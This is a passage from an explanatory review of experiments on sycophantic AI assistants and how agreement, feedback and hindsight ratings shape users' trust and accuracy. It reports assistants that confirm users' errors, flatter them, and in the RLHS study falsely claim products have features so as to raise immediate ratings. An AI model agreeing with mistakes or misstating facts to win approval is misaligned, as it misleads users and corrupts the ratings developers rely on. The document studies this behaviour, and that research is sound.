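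The table shows how often participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| | Dutch citizens | Civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| The score came from an algorithm | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| The score came from human experts | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| The teacher had a Dutch surname | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| The teacher had a Moroccan surname | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens followed the algorithm no more than they followed the experts, and civil servants followed it less, so there was no sign of automation bias, or extra deference to a machine. Citizens followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, whether the score came from the algorithm or the experts. The evidence for this effect is modest (*p* = 0.04 on a one-sided test, 0.08 on a two-sided one), and the pattern reversed among civil servants.

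The reversal may be due to a scandal. In January 2021, weeks before the civil servants took part, the Dutch government resigned over the tax authority's wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm had used nationality as one criterion for choosing which claims to inspect. Officials then checked those claims by hand, but the data protection authority ruled their investigations discriminatory too. A human check does little to correct an algorithm if the checker shares its bias. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

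Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied a common stereotype rather than each participant's own opinion, so they provide only indirect evidence about errors that an AI confirms. Their results also seem to conflict with those from the radiologists, who often followed wrong suggestions. One likely explanation is that the school board could check the advice more easily. It had the contrary evidence in plain words beside the score, while a radiologist could recognise a wrong suggestion only by reading the mammogram correctly herself. If so, people may resist a machine when contrary evidence is in front of them, but this does little to protect someone who sees no reason to look for it.

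### Students who asked about the wrong problem

In the experiment where students repaired faulty programs with an agreeing chatbot and a correcting one, Bo and colleagues also recorded the students' beliefs before and after, and what they did with the advice. Each student used one chatbot for a program that predicted people's incomes and the other for a program that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four faults in each program.

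Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They also rated 12 statements about it from −100 (sure the statement was false) to 100 (sure it was true). They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with the chatbot's help, and rated the statements again.

Both chatbots received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model had written with access to the solutions. The only difference was that one was told to be sycophantic. The two scored about the same on a standard computer science test. On 80 questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the correcting chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the agreeing one's 23% of the time. On open questions, which contained no mistake to agree with, there was no significant difference.

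| | Agreeing chatbot | Correcting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Share of their work that counted as over-reliance | 47% | 3% |
| Beliefs that began wrong | No significant change | Improved |
| Beliefs that began right | No significant change | No significant change |

The chatbots differed in how they affected students' mistaken beliefs, but not their correct ones. Bo and colleagues also used a measure that combined the direction of each belief with the student's confidence in it. On this measure, the agreeing chatbot left students' beliefs an estimated 22 points less accurate, though the effect was much smaller for students who used chatbots often. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly, so the correcting chatbot seems to have changed how sure students were more than which answer they favoured.

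The researchers counted a stretch of work as over-reliance when a student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student acted on the reply. A chatbot that corrects people can hardly produce this pattern, so the over-reliance figures need careful interpretation. A more informative finding is that students put misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to about the same degree. They were no more gullible with the agreeing chatbot, but much of the information they relied on from it confirmed their own mistakes.

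One student asked the agreeing chatbot about a problem the program didn't have. The chatbot confirmed that the problem existed and supplied code to fix it. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track, so when the code didn't run, they spent several more turns trying to repair it instead of asking whether they had the right problem.

Most students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, but they rated the correcting one higher for suggesting alternatives and felt their program had improved more with it.

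The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between real assistants. An ordinary assistant has no list of the user's misconceptions, and the researchers encouraged students to open with their own theories, which some wouldn't normally have done. Every student also used a chatbot, so we can't tell how many faults they would have found alone. With the agreeing chatbot, the programs were on average about as faulty at the end as at the start, which we would expect if agreement preserves mistakes more than it creates them.

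### When people reject a correction

Disagreement has drawbacks too, because people often reject correct advice that contradicts them. One student in Bo and colleagues' study believed that the income program couldn't be overfitting, which means fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The correcting chatbot rightly said that it was, but the student ignored the suggested repair, still believed that the chatbot was wrong, and rated its reliability as low.

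People also find accurate advice less credible when it is surprising. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which people read health advice and rated its credibility out of 5. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, while accurate but counterintuitive advice scored 3.12. That gap is about as large as the gap between advice from a human nurse (3.53) and advice from ChatGPT (3.21).

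Experts can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found in a trial with 50 doctors that access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnosis. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. The doctors who had access must have passed over some sound advice or never asked for it. Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the topic find that people distrust and override algorithms, even when told the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

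It may be possible to reduce such resistance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It also cites work suggesting that models help more when doctors are trained in AI or work with the model collaboratively.

Honest disagreement is less useful when people reject it, but that doesn't make agreement any better. If only one in ten tenants follows an adviser who contradicts them, *s* is 0.1, and 29 of the 100 end up wrong instead of 25. The always-agreeing assistant still leaves 30 wrong. It would do better than the honest adviser only if the adviser were less accurate than the tenants, or if contradicting them did some other harm. The most plausible such harm is that people stop using an assistant that corrects them and turn to a worse one.

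Disagreement can also help people who don't change their minds at once. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people who used the objective version more often became less sure of their opinions, though they changed them no more often than other participants did. On a question with a right answer, someone who has become less sure has more reason to check.

### How to detect confirmed errors

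A study that reports only average accuracy can completely miss that an assistant confirmed people's errors, because an assistant that agrees with everyone may leave the average about the same. Conlon and Schwardmann found a modest average gain in accuracy with an agreeable assistant, but it may still have confirmed many people's mistakes.

Researchers need to record each person's answer before the assistant gives advice, and report final accuracy separately for people whose first answer was wrong. They should randomly assign these people to an assistant that agrees with them, one that corrects them, or no assistant. Suppose that 40% of them find their error without an assistant, 70% find it after being corrected, and 15% find it after the assistant agrees with them. Agreement would then lower the rate by 25 percentage points. Without the unassisted group, researchers would see only the 55-point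 gap between the two assistants and might attribute all of it to agreement, even though 30 points come from the correction.

Studies should also measure people's confidence before and after the advice, because it can change even when their answer doesn't. Someone who goes from 60% to 90% sure of a wrong answer counts as unchanged in a tally of right and wrong answers, but she is probably less likely to look for her mistake and more likely to act on the answer.

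An experiment that tests whether agreement stops people from checking has to give them something to check. For example, the tenant could have her lease in another window, and the researchers could record whether she opened it and which clauses she read. Which clauses she read matters because people often check in a way that favours what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky on people who search online with terms that reflect their own hypothesis, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and don't notice that the results are one-sided. A tenant who searched her lease for "leaving early" would find a real clause about tenants who leave early, and might become more certain that she had nothing to send.

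## Whether trust corrects itself once results are known

In April, the tenant had little to judge each assistant by except whether it agreed with her. People may rely on agreement only until they learn how the advice turned out. In that case, unearned trust should fade wherever people see results. But people might still prefer agreement after seeing the results, or they might never see any.

Most experiments on sycophancy can't show whether trust corrects itself, because they measured trust before people knew how the AI's advice would turn out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, for example, people rated the agreeable model as more trustworthy after a single conversation.

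### Agreement before and after people know a model's accuracy

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) was the first thorough test with advice from a machine. Participants read 22 facts about someone at a speed-dating event and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The first 20 questions were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. The researchers measured reliance using the last ten, which people in the pilot had felt unsure about.

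In the first experiment, 301 people were not told whether the model was right. The model gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 questions, depending on the group, but it was right on 14 of them in every group. All groups saw identical predictions on the last ten questions. People who had seen the most agreement matched the model's answers more often than those who had seen the least (by 0.34 standard deviations), and switched to its answer more often when it contradicted them (by 0.49). They followed it more even when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, and trusted it more.

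Each model answered 14 of the 20 questions correctly, and so did the majority. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed 40% of the time got those six questions right and made six different mistakes. People relied most on the model that always agreed, which was the least useful because it could correct none of the majority's mistakes.

In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 other people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 questions. The model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them, and had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80%. On the last ten questions, people relied more on the more accurate model, by 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations on the two measures. Agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect on reliance.

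The simplest explanation is that people had been using agreement to estimate the model's accuracy, and no longer needed the estimate once they had the figure. They may also have used the figure to judge their own accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with a participant on ten. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so she was right on at most 14 questions and perhaps on as few as six. If the model disagrees with her on only four, she was right on at least 12. An accurate model that often contradicts her therefore gives her a reason to doubt herself and rely on it more. There was a hint of this in the results. People who knew the model was 80% accurate seemed to switch to its answers less often if it had agreed with them more, but that difference could be due to chance.

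Among people who knew the model was 80% accurate, agreement no longer affected what they did, but those who had seen more of it still rated the model as more competent and reliable, and perhaps trusted it slightly more. A survey alone would not have shown that the effect on behaviour had disappeared.

The researchers also helped participants by giving them the accuracy as a single figure, which chatbot users hardly ever have for their own questions. When participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments were told only whether each answer was wrong, agreement still raised their ratings of advisers, though much less than accuracy did.

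A third experiment, again without feedback, kept agreement and accuracy about the same but varied how sure people felt on the questions where the model agreed or disagreed with them. People relied on the model less when it contradicted something they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure on the questions where it agreed with them. If they had mostly been guessing on those questions, the contradiction made no detectable difference. A newcomer to a subject may therefore keep relying on an assistant that contradicts one of the few things she knows. This result is less secure than the others because the researchers had to exclude people who agreed with the model more often than planned, which left 308 of the 402 participants.

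### Feedback after each answer

Agreement can also affect how much people trust themselves. For *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. Participants judged 15 cases, ten of them hard, and saw an algorithm's prediction after giving their own. The algorithm agreed with them on nine, five or one of the hard cases. Half the participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested. Everyone then judged 15 more cases without feedback.

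Without feedback, people whose algorithm agreed with them on five hard cases were more confident in their own ability than people whose algorithm agreed on one, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Agreement on nine cases may have added a little more. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. Seeing the results apparently stopped people from treating the algorithm's agreement as proof of their own skill.

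Agreement had little effect on reliance in Fogliato and colleagues' study, with or without feedback. The apparent conflict with Lu and Yin's first experiment may arise because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and people learn little about an adviser when it agrees with a guess. They excluded 369 people who failed attention checks, and acknowledge that the remaining sample may have been too small to detect modest effects.

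Feedback reduced reliance. In the group that had seen the least agreement, people's final predictions matched the algorithm's in 66% of the later cases if they had received feedback and 76% if they hadn't. But feedback increased reliance in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021). In its two experiments, a total of 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some learned what each couple had decided, and some saw an explanation of which factors mattered most to the AI, either in general or for that couple.

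Learning the results made people move further towards the AI's predictions, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller and less consistent effect. (The researchers call this measure trust, but it is a measure of reliance.)

The two studies are compatible if feedback taught people how good the advice was, because they should then have relied more on a good adviser and less on a poor one. Ahn and colleagues' AI was more accurate on average than the participants. Fogliato and colleagues controlled agreement on the hard cases by switching between two models that gave opposite predictions. One of the two was always wrong, so the advice on those cases can't have been right much more than half the time.

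People's reliance on the AI increased more than their accuracy did. When the AI gave no explanations, seeing its predictions reduced people's average error by 14.6% without feedback and 18.5% with it. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that after following the AI had made someone's prediction worse, they tended to rely on it less for the next couple of predictions, and their error tended to rise. People seem to react strongly to a single bad result, even though it is weak evidence against an adviser that is usually right.

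People who see the results also don't easily learn when to rely on a system. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), all 272 participants were told after every decision whether they had correctly guessed a person's income bracket. Participants who could also see how accurate the AI was for similar people were still better at telling when to follow it. Evidently, people hadn't learned everything useful about where the AI was weak from ten practice questions and 40 real ones, all with immediate feedback.

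### Five conversations with a language model

These systems gave one-line predictions, whereas a chatbot can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from a chatbot's record when it can explain away a poor answer. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant in two of these conversations, so people couldn't judge it by how often it agreed. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

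The table shows how often people switched to the assistant's answer in that last conversation.

| | Had always been right | Had been right half the time | Had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, with feedback (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
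| Participant sure and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The last two rows come from a third experiment, in which the researchers randomly assigned some people to receive feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, the assistant that had been right was much more persuasive, but most people who were unsure still followed an assistant they had seen be wrong every time.

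Even without feedback, people in the second experiment rated the assistant that had always been wrong as mistaken more often than the one that had always been right (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But this didn't make them less likely to follow the assistant that had been wrong.

People relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, people whose adviser opposed their initial answer switched in 83% of first conversations when the adviser was the AI, compared with 50% when it was another participant. If ordinary users behave similarly, a sycophantic assistant doesn't need to agree with them to gain their trust, but agreeing is a good way to keep it, because people who aren't contradicted have less reason to look for mistakes.

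Jones and colleagues also had an AI model label the tactics in each conversation. When the assistant disagreed with someone, flattery in its opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of that person changing their answer. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so the flattery may not have caused the change.

Seeing that an assistant has been right gives people better grounds to trust it, but can also make them more vulnerable to its next mistake. In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, an assistant that had been right four times talked 67% of people out of the right answer, compared with 38% without feedback.

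These experiments show that four plain results can be enough to change how far people follow a chatbot. Because agreement was the same in every group, they did not test whether a good record would outweigh flattery.

### Ratings given in hindsight

If seeing results changes what people think of an assistant, a developer could wait until then to ask for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three options only by asking the assistant. The researchers scored the true usefulness of its advice as −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if she bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, for a maximum of 1.

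Let *U* be this usefulness. A rating at the end of the conversation reflects what the customer expects, and a rating in hindsight reflects what happens:

immediate rating ≈ E[*U*], given what she believes after talking to the assistant

hindsight rating ≈ E[*U*], given an outcome that the assistant's words can't alter

An assistant can raise the rating a user gives right away just by making her too optimistic, but to raise the rating she gives after seeing the results, it has to help her choose better.

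Liang and colleagues trained assistants on ratings from another AI model, which played the customer. Some assistants were rated straight after the conversation, and others after the customer had made a simulated purchase and found out whether it met her needs. With one small model and training method, immediate ratings produced an assistant that scored 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for true usefulness. Hindsight ratings produced lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher usefulness, at 0.18. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

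The researchers then had 200 people shop with assistants trained in each way. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who didn't buy anything received no further information.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
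| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average to buy nothing, though the assistants would look equally good to a developer who saw only the first row. Users' opinion of that assistant fell by more than a point once they knew the result, so approval did correct itself in this case.

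The assistant's fault in this study was overselling, which is related to sycophancy but not the same. On a separate test of how far an assistant's answers shift with the user's preferences, hindsight training made only a small difference (66.7%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings). Shopping is also easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Simulating the result of advice about a marriage would require a model that could predict how two particular people would behave.

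### When experience can't correct trust

In nearly all these studies, people got a clear result within minutes. That is much more like asking an assistant for a recipe or a weather forecast than asking whether to leave a job or forgive a sister.

Results may come too late to correct a user's trust. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether her plan to open a café is sound, and it encourages her. She may not know for three years whether the assistant was right, and by then its developer will probably have replaced the model. Jones and colleagues had to change models between experiments because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Early signs may not help her much either. In Liang and colleagues' theory, each period counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is 10% a month, a rating after one month reflects only 10% of what is at stake, and a rating after a year reflects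 72%.

There may also be too few results to show which adviser is better. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After ten known results from each, the worse adviser has about a 22% chance of having done at least as well as the better one. After 40 results each, that chance is about 3%. Someone who asks for recipes could reach 40 results in a few months, but few people have 40 serious quarrels or even ten career changes.

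Users never see some results, often because of their own actions. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice and so never learns how she would have done. The tenant likewise never saw the result that would have exposed the first assistant's mistake, because she posted her letter.

Wrong advice about a relationship can seem right because the person followed it. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister. The chance that her sister will make peace is 70% if the woman apologises and 20% if she doesn't. An assistant tells the woman that she did nothing wrong and that her sister is too stubborn to make peace. If she believes this and doesn't apologise, there is an 80% chance that the prediction will come true, although an apology would probably have ended the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement made people less willing to apologise,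 so it may also make them less likely to discover that the assistant was wrong.

Even when a result does arrive, it can be hard to tell whether the assistant's advice caused it. The café may fail because of a bad location or a recession, and its owner can't repeat the same three years without the assistant's encouragement. A person who likes her adviser can easily blame the failure on something else.

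She may also ask the assistant what went wrong. If she says that her sister still hasn't called and that this shows how stubborn her sister is, a sycophantic assistant will probably agree, and she will take the silence as further evidence that its first answer was right. The assistant could reinforce her view without saying anything false, by picking true evidence that fits it, as in the number puzzle Batista and Griffiths used.

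People may also carry trust over from questions they can check to questions they can't. Lu and Yin warn that users may assume a model is as accurate on unfamiliar tasks as on those they have seen it do. After a year of watching the assistant fix her spreadsheets and plan her meals, the woman may have good reason to trust it with both. But she can't learn from those results whether it would have taken her sister's side if her sister had asked first.

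## Experiments that separate agreement from accuracy

The assistant that misread the tenant's lease differed from the other one by agreeing with her, being wrong, and praising her. If a hundred tenants trusted it half a point more, agreement might have added 0.8 points and praise 0.2, while the error subtracted 0.5. If the error had instead subtracted a full point, the tenants would have trusted both assistants equally, and an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that agreement has no effect on trust.

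Any comparison between a sycophantic assistant and an honest one mixes the effect of agreement with the effects of other differences. Naveed and Fain's instructions, for example, changed how often the assistant agreed, how often it held to a correct answer and how it spoke. To isolate agreement, researchers need a factorial design, which varies each property independently so that every combination occurs.

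Agreement and accuracy are hard to vary independently. When a question has two possible answers, an assistant that agrees with a user's wrong answer must be wrong, and one that disagrees must be right. Pescetelli and Yeung avoided this problem by controlling each adviser's rates of agreement and accuracy over many questions, and Lu and Yin did something similar with a machine's predictions. But this can change what agreement is evidence of. Pescetelli and Yeung's inaccurate, agreeable adviser agreed with wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so an ideal participant would have become slightly less sure of her answer when it agreed.

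When a question has more than two options, an assistant can contradict a mistaken user and still be wrong. This lets researchers compare individual answers as well as advisers as a whole.

### Thirty answers from a scripted assistant

In May 2026, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran registered a trial of this kind in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*. They planned to recruit 800 adults in the United States and ask each of them 40 multiple-choice questions. After 30 of these, the respondent sees an AI answer, reports how likely she thinks it is to be correct, and rates it from 0 to 5 stars. Half the respondents get English and maths questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test. The others get questions about American demographic groups on subjects people often get wrong. Within each half, some respondents learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer and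 some learn it afterwards.

After the respondent answers, a randomiser picks the AI's answer. One version of the assistant agrees with mistaken respondents more often than the other.

| | More agreeable version | Less agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| **When the respondent is right** | | |
| Agrees, so is correct | 75% | 75% |
| Disagrees, so is wrong | 25% | 25% |
| **When the respondent is wrong** | | |
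| Agrees, so is wrong | 45% | 25% |
| Disagrees and is correct | 44% | 47% |
| Disagrees and is also wrong | 11% | 28% |

For someone who gets 60% of the questions right, the more agreeable version agrees 63% of the time and the less agreeable version 55%. The two versions are nearly equally accurate, at 62.6% and 63.8% respectively. This small difference hardly matters when researchers compare individual answers, but slightly favours the less agreeable version when they compare the two versions as a whole.

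Each AI answer comes with an explanation based on one of ten prewritten templates, so the wording doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct or agrees with the respondent. Respondents answer the last ten questions without an AI answer. Before starting these, they predict how well they will do, which lets Caprini and colleagues test whether the more agreeable version has made people misjudge their own ability.

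### Reasons to rate honestly

Survey respondents have little reason to think about how many stars an answer deserves. Caprini and colleagues pay respondents for answering the questions correctly and reward them for reporting their true beliefs about the AI. For the ratings, they borrow a method from research on hiring. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) had employers rate CVs they knew were invented, then used the ratings to match the employers with real job seekers, so an employer who rated carelessly could expect worse matches.

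In the trial by Caprini and colleagues, respondents rate each answer by whether they would want that type of answer from an assistant, knowing that their ratings will affect the answers an AI gives. Someone who gives five stars to agreement she doesn't want therefore risks getting more of it. The researchers screen out anyone who misunderstands how the ratings work, and also ask respondents what they would pay for access to an AI that fits their ratings.

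These incentives should make the ratings more honest, but they may also make them more thoughtful than an ordinary thumbs-up. If people value correctness more when they stop to think, the trial may underestimate how much everyday ratings reward agreement.

### A model of the ratings

Let *C* be 1 if the AI's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *A* be 1 if it agrees with the respondent and 0 if it doesn't. The average rating is then

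rating = *α* + *βC* + *γA* + *δCA*.

The table shows what this gives for each kind of answer, with invented ratings from people who already know the truth.

| The AI's answer | Average rating | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and disagrees | *α* | 1.5 stars |
| Correct and disagrees | *α* + *β* | 3.5 stars |
| Wrong and agrees | *α* + *γ* | 1.8 stars |
| Correct and agrees | *α* + *β* + *γ* + *δ* | 4.0 stars |

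Here *β* is 2.0, so people rate a contradiction 2.0 stars higher when it turns out to be right. Agreeing with someone who now knows that she and the AI were both wrong adds 0.3 stars (*γ*). The interaction, *δ*, is 0.2, so agreement adds 0.2 stars more when the answer is correct, or 0.5 stars in total.

The coefficients mean something different if people rate answers before they know the truth. *β* then shows only how well they can spot a correct answer. Someone who cares about correctness but can't recognise it will rate right and wrong contradictions equally, so her *β* will be zero. Her *γ* will include her guess about who is right as well as any liking for agreement.

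Respondents' stated beliefs can help to separate the two. Suppose a respondent thinks that an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, and gives it the average of the ratings she would give if she knew it was right or wrong, weighted by *p*. Her rating is then *α* + *βp* + *γA* + *δpA*. If *p* is *p*₁ for an answer that agrees with her and *p*₀ for one that doesn't, agreement raises her rating by

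*β*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *γ* + *δp*₁.

If *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₀ is 0.4 in the invented example, agreement adds 1.26 stars. Of these, 0.8 come from her belief that the AI is more likely to be right when it agrees, and 0.46 from liking agreement. A developer who saw only the ratings couldn't separate the two effects.

When a respondent is right 60% of the time, the less agreeable version is correct in 82% of the answers that agree with her and 42% of those that don't, so agreement should raise her confidence in an answer by 40 points. With the more agreeable version, the figures are 71% and 48%, so agreement should raise her confidence by only about 24 points. If respondents' stated confidence rises just as much with both versions, they are failing to account for how readily the second one agrees, and some of their trust is unearned.

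The interaction between agreement and correctness is the hardest coefficient to estimate. Whether a correct answer agrees with the respondent depends on whether she was right, and Caprini and colleagues can randomise the AI's answers but not whether people know the material. Someone who has just learned she was right may feel generous and rate everything higher, which would look like a preference for correct agreement. The researchers plan to adjust for differences between people and between questions, but this doesn't remove the effect.

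*γ* is safer, as long as the researchers calculate it only from questions that respondents got wrong. They can then compare the AI's wrong answers that agreed with the respondent against those that didn't, and each person saw one kind or the other at random.

### What the results could mean

Caprini and colleagues do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026. They expected the trial to detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between wrong answers that agree with the user and wrong answers that disagree, among people who know the truth. The smallest effect in their pilot was 0.62, but they didn't report its direction.

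If agreement raises users' ratings before they know the truth but not afterwards, they were probably treating agreement as evidence of accuracy. That would support the view that trusting those who agree is reasonable, and developers could fix much of the problem by collecting ratings after users learn the truth.

If agreement still raises the ratings of answers that people know are wrong, they like being agreed with for its own sake. This would be strong evidence that agreement can win approval without better advice, although some people might just be relieved that the AI found the question hard too. A negative *γ* would mean that people resent an assistant for confirming their mistake. A developer who asked for ratings only after users learned the correct answer would then be training its model against sycophancy.

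People might also reward agreement only when it is correct. The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed provide only mixed evidence of this, and agreement was not randomly assigned in those data, so the trial would be a better test.

The most worrying result would be a small *β* after people learn the truth, because it would mean they give little credit to an assistant that correctly contradicted them. Such people would be hard to help even with perfect feedback. If *β* were small for questions about demographic groups but not for those about English and maths, it would suggest that people resist correction mainly where their political identity is involved.

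A star rating measures approval, not trust. The respondent's belief that the AI is correct is closer to trust in its competence, but it is only about a single answer.

### Controls and their costs

The trial compares agreement with disagreement, so we can't tell from *γ* whether agreement gained approval or disagreement lost it. A neutral assistant could help to answer this. Ibrahim and colleagues included one, and used benchmark tests, an AI judge and participants' own impressions to check that all their assistants behaved as intended. Adding a neutral assistant takes more preparation and more participants. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups usually takes about 400 people in each, so a neutral group of that size would raise the total from about 800 to about 1,200.

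An assistant that declines to choose an option on a quiz is neither right nor wrong, so quiz experiments need a different kind of neutral answer. Researchers could have people rate the AI's answers to some questions that the people haven't answered themselves. The AI would then be right or wrong without agreeing or disagreeing with a stated answer, though many people would still form an opinion of their own.

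A group with no assistant shows whether the advice had any effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but that neither changed their behaviour when money was at stake. People's confidence in their decisions averaged 82.7 with AI advice, 83.4 with human advice and 78.7 with none, and these differences weren't significant. Without the group that had no advice, a researcher might have thought that both advisers had made people confident. But people with no assistant have nothing to rate, and they may spend less time thinking about the problem. Researchers might therefore need to give them something comparable to do, such as writing down their reasons.

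Caprini and colleagues keep wording from varying with agreement. This prevents wording from distorting their results but doesn't reveal its effect, which can be large. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings of AI responses by 1,396 people and found that length, formatting and the language of refusal were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people had been asked about. An experimenter who lets agreeable answers run longer than critical ones may therefore be measuring a preference for length.

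To learn what tone does, researchers have to vary it separately from content, as Raux and Zuo are doing in the project that LaMontagne describes. Two levels of tone may not be enough. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as responses became more validating. An experiment that compared only the least and most validating responses could easily have found no difference in either.

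Combining five levels of tone with agreement and correctness gives 20 kinds of answer. Testing whether tone changes the effect of agreement requires an especially large sample, because with two levels of each, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. Showing each person several tones would require fewer participants, but they would probably notice what the researchers were varying.

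Participants who notice what an experiment is testing may rate the assistant as they think the researchers expect, or as they think a sensible person should. They may also blame the experiment for anything odd, as many did in Carro's study. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by labelling their assistants only A, B and C. Whoever judges the outcomes shouldn't know which assistant was used either. Naveed and Fain's AI grader wasn't told which assistant had commented on an email or whether it was reading a first or final draft. Researchers who keep participants uninformed usually need to explain the experiment to them afterwards, as Caprini and colleagues plan to do. Results from uninformed participants also may not apply to users who have heard that chatbots flatter people.

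A study that runs for several weeks can show whether a first impression lasts. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, feeling understood was the only reaction measured after each conversation that increased over time. The researchers recruited 1,400 people and offered those with an assistant a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations, but 15.7% of them didn't finish. Dropouts can bias the results if people leave because they dislike their assistant, although the rates didn't differ significantly between the three assistants. Paying people to come back also hides whether they would have done so without the money. To find out, researchers could leave the assistant available for a few unpaid weeks afterwards and count who uses it.

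### Letting people choose an adviser

Giving participants a real choice between assistants at the end of an experiment tests whether they act on their ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann limited the expense by rarely carrying out the choice, but people have little reason to think hard about a choice that will probably never take effect. Participants also have to try more than one assistant before choosing, and may judge each by comparing it with the previous one.

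In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) describe nine experiments with 360 people in total. Participants answered questions with two computerised advisers in turn, then chose which of the two to hear from on each later question. Some experiments used boxes of dots, and others asked about the dates of historical events, with or without feedback on each answer. The table shows how often people chose the first adviser in each pair. An asterisk marks results that differ significantly from an even split.

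| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83%* |

Without feedback, people preferred the more agreeable of two similarly accurate advisers. When choosing between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, they split about evenly, though many individuals had a strong preference. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser.

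This result is more encouraging than the ratings in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, where people who had feedback still trusted an adviser somewhat more for agreeing with them. But the drop from 63% to 52% in the middle row could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that feedback removes the preference for agreement. The accurate adviser on dates was also unusually good, missing the true year by about four years on average, compared with 16 for the agreeable one. Few users will see such an obvious difference between two assistants.

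### What a quiz leaves out

Caprini and colleagues' assistant is much less accurate than current models would be on SAT-style questions, and when people are right, it contradicts them a quarter of the time. Respondents who see the correct answers may come to distrust it in general, which could weaken any effect of agreement.

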